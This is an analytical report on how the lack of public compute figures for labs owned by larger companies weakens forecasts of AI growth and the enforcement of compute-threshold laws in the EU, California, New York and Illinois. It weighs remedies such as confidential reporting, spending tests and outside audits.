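The same interval covers more time when growth is slower. A ratio of 2.5 equals eight months of growth if compute quadruples every year, but 27 months if it grows by 50% a year. The missing data would therefore do more harm in a slowdown, when forecasters would most want to know whether a lab had stopped growing.

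### Why growth rates suffer more than levels

Epoch AI's central estimates are that Google DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.58 million at the end of 2025, a 3.8-fold increase.

Growth is the second number divided by the first, so it includes the errors in both. Epoch AI gives no interval for growth, but one follows from the two interval ratios if the errors are lognormal:

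(ln R)² = (ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² − 2ρ × ln R₁ × ln R₂

R₁ (3.6) and R₂ (2.5) are the interval ratios for the two years, and R is the interval ratio for growth. The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors in the two years move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if an overestimate in one year always comes with a matching overestimate in the other.

| Correlation between the two years' errors | Growth in 2025 (90% interval) | Interval ratio |
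|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7-fold to 8.3-fold | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.1-fold to 6.7-fold | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6-fold to 5.6-fold | 2.2 |

If the errors were unrelated, the data would hardly constrain a forecast. Two more years of growth would multiply DeepMind's compute by about 3 at 1.7-fold a year, or by about 69 at 8.3-fold a year.

The errors in the two years' estimates are almost certainly correlated, because Epoch AI used much of the same evidence and many of the same methods for both. If it overestimates the number of TPUs that Google gets for each dollar, for example, it probably does so in both years, and dividing one year's estimate by the other's cancels most of that error. If the correlation is above about 0.7, outsiders know DeepMind's growth better than its level in 2025.

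Epoch AI extended its 2025 estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's computing power back to 2024, so its central figures are 44% for 2024 and 46% for 2025. Google's working chips grew 3.6-fold in the same period, so nearly all of DeepMind's estimated 3.8-fold growth comes from the growth of Google's whole fleet. DeepMind's computing power would have grown about sevenfold if its share rose from 30% to 60%, but only 2.4-fold if the share fell from 60% to 40%. All four percentages are within Epoch AI's ranges.

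A longer series would help, because the error in total growth is spread over more years. If the two estimates had the same interval ratios but were three years apart, average growth of 3.8-fold a year would have an interval of about 2.9-fold to 4.9-fold, even if the errors were unrelated. But a three-year average can't show whether Google gave DeepMind more chips last year.

### The case that the loss is tolerable

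Chip supply limits the labs' combined computing power, and outsiders can estimate that supply fairly well. World AI compute was growing about 2.6-fold a year in late 2026. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so much of the capacity for the next two years can already be seen under construction. A forecaster who knows how many chips will exist can set a maximum for the labs' combined compute without knowing how Google divides up its own chips.

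Other uncertainties can also be much larger than the uncertainty about a lab's share of its parent company's chips. The top of Epoch AI's range for the number of agents is 5.2 times the bottom, while the top of the range for DeepMind's share of Google's chips is 2.1 times the bottom. Combining the two to forecast how many agents DeepMind could run raises the ratio only from 5.2 to about 6.1, if the range for agents is treated as a 90% interval. Changes in efficiency also matter a great deal. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

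Outsiders can also observe what labs achieve with their compute. Benchmarks show how capable the released models are, and rental prices show whether chips are scarce. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They also mention a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that links AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research, and so depends more on revenue figures than on chip counts.

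This is a good defence of forecasts about the industry as a whole. It works less well for forecasts about one lab, partly because revenue and benchmarks are poor guides to compute. Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Applying that ratio to its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 would have given an estimate of $18.5 billion in compute spending, more than three times the actual $5.6 billion. Even this rough method can't be used for DeepMind, because its revenue figure is missing.

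Benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because a better score can come from new methods instead of more compute. GPT-5, for example, probably beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

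### How a parent can reallocate chips unseen

The supply limit also only loosely constrains any single lab, because a parent company can raise its lab's share of compute much faster than the world can make chips. The five leading labs used only about 38–51% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so there was plenty left for them to take over.

Suppose Google's working fleet of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, in line with the world total. DeepMind's compute would grow fourfold if its share of the fleet rose from 46% to 70%, but only 1.7-fold if its share fell to 30%. Chip sales, satellite images and Alphabet's capital expenditure would be the same in both cases. Rental prices might not change either, if the chips moved between DeepMind and Google's advertising business.

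Outsiders can't be sure whether a lab's share is rising or falling. Epoch AI notes that some industry observers think Google lost confidence in DeepMind during 2026, which could have lowered DeepMind's share. At Meta, Epoch AI thinks the lab's share has probably grown since mid-2025.

A lab's computing power can change very differently from its parent company's, as it did at SpaceX. Computing power at SpaceX's Colossus sites grew about 2.5-fold between the end of 2025 and late 2026, but the amount left for its own lab after it rented out capacity may have shrunk by more than a third or grown by a quarter. Outsiders could learn about those rentals from public contracts, whereas Google and Meta can move chips between their own teams without a contract.

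Reallocation has a limit, however, because DeepMind can't use more than all of Google's chips. Raising its share from 46% to 100% would multiply its compute by 2.2, and Google could do that only once. If compute triples every year, growth of that size takes about eight and a half months. A more realistic rise to 70% would equal between four and five months of growth. Reallocation can therefore make a forecast for a single year badly wrong, but it can't sustain a faster trend for long.

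The supply limit will also tighten if the labs keep growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If all five leading labs quadrupled their compute each year from the end of 2025 while the world total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it sometime between mid-2027 and spring 2028. Their combined compute could then grow only as fast as supply, although one lab could still grow faster if another grew more slowly.

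Labs can also shift compute internally, and this affects independent labs just as much. Final training runs took about 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. A lab could therefore make its next final run several times larger by cutting back on experiments, without adding any chips. Such a change would not appear in figures for the lab's total compute.

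### Trends fitted only to labs that disclose

Forecasters tend to fit trends to the labs for which data are available, and those labs may not be typical. Todd's revenue chart covers the frontier companies but excludes Google's Gemini. He puts revenue growth at 3.2-fold for 2024, 4.7-fold for 2025 and, at an annual rate, eightfold for early 2026. Growth accelerated partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total. Including a large business that was growing more slowly would lower these rates, but Google doesn't publish the revenue figures needed to tell whether Gemini is such a business.

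Epoch AI's capacity estimates give an idea of how large this selection bias could be for compute.

| Group | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.59 million | 2.93 million | 4.9-fold |
| Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI | 0.87 million | 3.21 million | 3.7-fold |
| All five | 1.46 million | 6.15 million | 4.2-fold |

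On the central estimates, a trend based on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would overstate the growth of all five labs. But the 3.7-fold figure depends heavily on the assumption that DeepMind's share hardly changed, so the trend could overstate growth by more, be about right, or understate it.

Missing data could plausibly bias forecasts upward. Independent labs need outside money to grow, and they produce investor papers and prospectuses to raise it, so the labs with the best data may be the ones expanding fastest. A lab with a rich parent can expand without producing these documents.

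Selection can also distort estimates of how labs use their compute. Epoch AI publishes a full spending breakdown only for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies with enough data. MiniMax and Z.ai were behind the leading labs and may have skipped some experiments, so applying their spending pattern to DeepMind could overstate the share of DeepMind's research compute that goes to final runs.

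For training FLOP, the bias probably goes the other way. The largest known run has to be one that someone has been able to estimate, so secrecy at the leading labs makes the trend look flatter than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

### When a forecast depends on an estimate

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects probability forecasts from many people, has a question on the largest AI training run. To score the forecasters, someone eventually has to resolve such a question by deciding what the right answer was. The leading labs rarely publish their training FLOP, so the answer will often have to come from an outside estimate. Epoch AI's database of more than 3,200 AI systems is an obvious source.

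In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Perhaps no lab had done a larger run than Grok 4's, or perhaps one had but nobody had enough evidence to estimate its size. A forecasting question that relied on Epoch's list would get the same answer in either case.

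Suppose forecasters are asked whether any training run will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP by a certain date, and the answer counts as yes only if a published estimate shows it. One forecaster is 90% sure that such a run will happen but thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone will publish an estimate of it in time. The right forecast is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. A reader could easily mistake this for doubt about the run, when most of the doubt is about whether an estimate will be published.

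The scoring makes the problem worse. A common method, the Brier score, penalises forecasters by the square of their error. If the run takes place but no estimate appears, the question resolves as "no". Someone who forecast 90% then gets a penalty of 0.81, while someone who forecast 36% gets 0.13. The method therefore rewards forecasters for knowing what Epoch AI is likely to publish, which the question isn't meant to measure.

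A question that relies on a published estimate can also resolve incorrectly. If the question is whether a total exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, and the central estimate is 1.1 × 10²⁷ with a 90% interval from half to twice that figure, the question resolves as "yes" even though there is about a 41% chance that the true total was below 10²⁷. Later evidence may also change the estimate after the forecasters have their scores, as Amazon's disclosure changed the Trainium2 count.

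The organisers of a forecast could ask separately whether a run will happen and whether anyone will publish an estimate of it. That would make the 36% easier to interpret, but they would still need evidence to resolve the first question. They could also cancel the question if no estimate appears. This would avoid a false "no", but forecasters would be scored only on runs that outsiders can estimate, so their scores would show little about how well they predict the most secretive labs.

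## What happens to laws that depend on compute?

The European Union and three US states impose extra safety duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. These laws can still be enforced without public data, because a regulator can demand figures that the public never sees. But without those figures, outsiders can't check whether a developer that reported nothing should have reported. A merger can bring a small lab under stricter duties, but it also makes a test based on the lab's spending harder to apply.

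### Four laws and two thresholds

The EU's AI Act has the lower threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total, or of learning that it will. The developer can present evidence that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

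The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws comes from earlier federal policy (DLA Piper, 2025). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the four current laws has a similar rule for clusters.

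The three state laws share most of their definitions. California's SB 53 came first (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow it closely (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), which phases in its main duties in 2027 and 2028.

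| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million, with affiliates | Over $500 million, with affiliates | Over $500 million, with affiliates |
| Developers report to | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
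| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The laws also differ in which computation they count. The state laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU total covers work intended to improve a model before release, and the Act gives generating synthetic data as an example. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate text for that training. If the generation counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is above the states' threshold. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that it doesn't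 count.

In all three states, a company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Normally every three months, they must also send the regulator a summary of any assessment of such risks from their own internal use of models.

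Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. But the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so the revenue test also determines whether a company can be fined for breaking these rules.

### What regulators can demand and what the public sees

None of the four laws requires developers to publish a model's training FLOP. When a frontier developer releases a model, the three state laws require a transparency report that gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. All three state laws let developers remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security, but developers must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

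A transparency report is weak evidence that the developer puts the model above 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer can meet the reporting requirement with a system card (a document about a model's abilities, tests and risks), and labs also publish system cards for smaller models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois law encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but does not require it.

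New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements with them. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. These lists will help outsiders notice a missing developer or model, but only if they already have reason to think it belongs there.

The Commission can obtain much more than it publishes. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and the Commission can require them to hand it over. This power also covers models well below 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2025, the Commission proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10²² FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance*. The final guidelines raised that figure to 10²³. A developer that never notified the Commission about a model of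 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still have to disclose the model's training compute if asked.

State regulators have weaker tools. Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois must identify the developer, its offices, main owners and contacts, and include any other information the regulator requires. Either regulator could presumably add training FLOP to the form, but a company that considers itself below the threshold doesn't file one. California has no such filing, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand a FLOP total. To investigate a developer that hasn't come forward, a state would have to rely on the general powers of its attorney general.

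### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had used these powers to request information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. If this account is right, the widely reported figure of 30 refers to companies the Commission asked about training data and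 copyright, and the number it asked about safety is unknown.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the Commission's requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified two of them in October. The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab 48.

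A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. These powers don't depend on how a company organises its accounts, so the Commission can ask Google for the training FLOP of a Gemini model even though Alphabet doesn't report on Google DeepMind separately.

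None of these accounts of the requests mentions training FLOP, so there is no public evidence yet that the Commission is checking which models exceed 10²⁵. A model's release date also affects what the Commission can enforce, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but not to GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the cut-off.

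### Which models can outsiders classify?

For some models, the published figures and outside estimates are good enough to show which thresholds apply.

| Model | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Very likely |
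| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Very likely | Unknown |

The range for GPT-4.5 is wide, but all of it lies above both thresholds. A model with an equally uncertain estimate would have an unclear status under the state laws if the central value was between about 4.7 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A lab whose training compute grows fivefold a year would go from the lower figure to the higher one in about 11 months, so the doubt is temporary for the largest models. It can last much longer for smaller labs and for the cheaper models that leading labs also sell.

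Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether GPT-5 is above the compute threshold. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a frontier developer anyway because of GPT-4.5, but the state laws require a transparency report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. If OpenAI released a similar model without a report with those laws in force, the public couldn't tell whether it had broken them.

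Employees could fill part of this gap. California and Illinois protect "covered employees" who report violations, but the term includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs may know the FLOP total but not be covered. General whistleblower laws might protect that engineer.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". One factor it must consider is whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. The legislature would have to pass any change.

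### An invented lab before and after its purchase

Suppose an independent lab called Fernhill has $60 million in yearly revenue. It rents 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, or about $350 million a year, and spends another $150 million a year on research staff. It trains a model on all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The run takes 1.37 × 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $96 million in rent. A listed company with $50 billion in yearly revenue then buys Fernhill.

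| Test | Before the purchase | Just after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue with affiliates above $500 million | No, $60 million | Yes, about $50 billion |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required |
| Yearly outside audit in Illinois, from 2028 | Not required | Required |
| Training cost of the model | $96 million, from invoices | $96 million at market price, perhaps $48 million at the parent's own cost |

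The purchase doesn't change Fernhill's model, staff or chips, but it makes Fernhill a large developer because its parent is now an affiliate. Fernhill therefore faces more oversight, even if the parent's accounts don't show Fernhill's spending separately.

The timing is less certain because the laws refer to revenue in the previous calendar year, when the buyer wasn't yet an affiliate. A state could count the buyer's revenue immediately, but Fernhill could argue that it doesn't become a large developer until the following January. Illinois also gives a new large developer 90 days before the audit duty begins.

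Only control makes a company an affiliate, so an investor with a large minority stake but no control would not bring Fernhill under the stricter duties. The affiliate test also doesn't matter for a lab that already has enough revenue of its own. SpaceX's purchase of xAI made no difference for this reason, since xAI and X together had about $3 billion of revenue in 2025.

Under the New York and Illinois laws, however, a large developer with private owners must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it. A large developer whose ultimate parent is a listed company only has to list owners with at least 50%. A private lab with $600 million of revenue would therefore disclose less about its ownership after a listed company bought it.

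Spending tests are harder to apply after a merger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the developer would have had to calculate that cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

Under this rule, Fernhill would have gotten the same result before and after the purchase, even though its parent's chips have no rental invoice. But the result depends heavily on prices. Fernhill's run would have been $4 million below the law's threshold. If rental prices had been 30% higher, the run would have cost $125 million and the law would have covered it. A developer would also have more freedom to choose a "market" price for custom chips such as Google's TPUs, because fewer suppliers rent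 them out.

New York's legislature at first included a $100 million compute-cost test in the RAISE Act too. The final version omits it because Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsor replaced much of the text with language from the California law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Objections to counting FLOP

Critics argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. For example, Epoch AI estimates that better post-training has recently reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given capability tenfold. With that reduction, a model that once needed about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly all of it for pre-training, would need only about 5.5 × 10²⁵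 to be just as capable. It would then fall below the states' threshold but still be above the EU's.

The laws count reinforcement learning, so a lab can't avoid them by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. But they may not cover a model if two companies share the work. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another improves it with 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model is above the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. The Commission's guidelines treat the second company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

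Distillation creates a larger gap, because a small model can gain some of the abilities of a much larger model using a fraction of the FLOP. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce. The final version dropped that clause, and the other two state laws have nothing similar.

The thresholds do not count compute used for inference. A company that lets a model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times and keeps the best answer uses about 1,000 times as much inference compute as it would for one attempt. The repeated attempts may solve problems that the model would normally fail, but they do not add to its training compute.

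The threshold also doesn't cover most of a lab's research, since final training runs took only about 10–23% of research compute spending at three companies. Experiments matter for safety because a lab may discover a dangerous ability or method in a small model. But the state laws don't exempt models that a lab never releases. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model above the threshold, and a large frontier developer must report on the risks of using such models internally.

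Fixed thresholds also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million with 8-bit numbers or $140 million with 16-bit. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the same run will cost $21 million to $42 million in three years. The $500 million revenue test exempts small companies from the strictest state duties. The EU has no such test, and a run just above its threshold already costs as little as $7 million.

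Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. In 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best available measure for legal certainty, as Mondaq reported. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

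That is a convincing defence of the EU's approach, because the Commission can designate smaller models and developers can contest the presumption. It is less convincing for the state laws, which use the threshold as a strict boundary, so a state regulator can't extend them to a capable model just below it. The thresholds also identify the companies with the largest budgets more reliably than they catch a company that copies them cheaply.

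### Regulating companies by research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a different trigger for regulation: a large amount of company spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. The rules would apply to the company as a whole, including its security, internal use of models and general safety practices, whatever the size of a particular training run.

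This would answer several objections to FLOP thresholds. Experiments and reinforcement learning would count, and a company couldn't escape by training a more efficient model unless it also cut its total spending. But a company that distils models cheaply could still avoid the rules. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would have cost only about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek certainly spent more than that on research overall, but the cost of the run is little evidence of whether its total was near $1 billion.

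Current accounts are detailed enough to apply a $1 billion test to the largest labs. Anthropic exceeded that threshold several times over in the first half of 2026 alone. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research in 2025 and the research expense of SpaceX's AI segment in 2024 were also above it, though SpaceX's figure includes the social network X. Meta and OpenAI publish no comparable figure, but estimates of their chips and cloud bills leave little doubt that both exceed the threshold.

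The accounts are not enough to decide closer cases. Suppose Fernhill expands after the purchase, uses 60,000 of its parent's H100s for research all year, and spends $200 million on staff.

| Price of a chip-hour | Compute | Compute and staff | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, the parent's own cost | $526 million | $726 million | No |
| $2, the market rate | $1,051 million | $1,251 million | Yes |

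The law would have to specify which price of computing power to use, or the parent company could choose the lower one. It would also have to define AI research. If the definition included models that recommend advertisements or rank search results, the test would be easy to apply to a large parent, but the law would also cover companies whose AI poses none of the risks it is meant to address.

A law based on spending therefore can't rely on published accounts alone. Companies near the limit would have to calculate their spending separately, under rules written for this purpose, and a regulator would need access to the underlying records. For those companies, a spending limit isn't clearly easier to check than a FLOP limit, although it covers more of what a lab does.

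### A separate accounting line

Securities regulators or accounting bodies could require listed companies to report the compute expense of their AI labs. Forecasters would gain the most, because they would then have an audited record of compute spending at Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Companies could object that the line would reveal their chip costs to suppliers and competitors. Allocating costs is a more serious difficulty, because a lab's share of common data-centre costs depends heavily on the method used. The rules would need to specify a method, which would increase accounting costs and might not match how executives run the company.

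The line would also do little to help apply the existing thresholds. A yearly expense in dollars doesn't show how much compute went into one training run, and private companies wouldn't have to publish it. Investors may not need the figure either, which weakens the case for putting it in accounts written for them.

### Confidential reports with published totals

Developers could instead report their capacity and the FLOP used in each large training run to a regulator, which would publish only totals. The state laws already handle reports of serious incidents this way. California will publish anonymous, combined information about them from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

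Totals would be difficult to anonymise because there are so few leading labs. On the central estimates for the end of 2025, the five largest labs had 6.15 million H100-equivalents. If a regulator published that total, anyone could subtract estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI and get about 2.6 million for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs together. Google could then subtract its own lab's figure to estimate how much Meta's lab had.

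Training totals can also reveal something about a model's design. A rival that guesses from a model's speed that it has 100 billion active parameters could use a published total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to estimate that it was trained on 50 trillion tokens, under the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. That information has commercial value, although Meta published the parameter count, token count and training total for Llama 3.1.

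A regulator could avoid most of this by publishing how many models fall into each broad band of training compute, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and above 10²⁷. Rivals would learn little from the bands, but forecasters would not have to wait for an outside estimate to find out whether a run had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP.

Confidential files would still be a target for hackers and foreign governments, especially if they included the locations of clusters. The law might also not fully protect them from disclosure. Illinois exempts incident reports, risk assessments and unredacted audit reports from its freedom-of-information law, but its new exemptions don't cover disclosure statements. If the state required FLOP totals in those statements, developers would have to rely on general protections for trade secrets.

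This remedy also depends on the companies that report. Published totals can't reveal that a developer wrongly left itself out.

### Outside audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the materials it needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises and not copy them. The public gets a summary and a redacted report.

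The audit covers the developer's compliance with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, but the law doesn't list the FLOP count among the things to check. Only companies that count as large frontier developers need an audit, so it won't find a company that has wrongly classified itself as smaller.

An audit of compute would have to start below the legal threshold. For example, a state could require one for any model that its developer estimates at more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor could compare the training logs with the chip-hours and check that the total includes post-training. It could then certify whether the model exceeded the legal threshold without publishing the total. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer have only the developer's word.

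The extra audits would cost money, and some of the audited companies would turn out to have no further duties. Few people have both the technical knowledge and the independence to do the work, and each auditor given access to training systems adds a security risk. A dishonest developer could still avoid an audit by reporting a figure below the level at which audits begin.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly.
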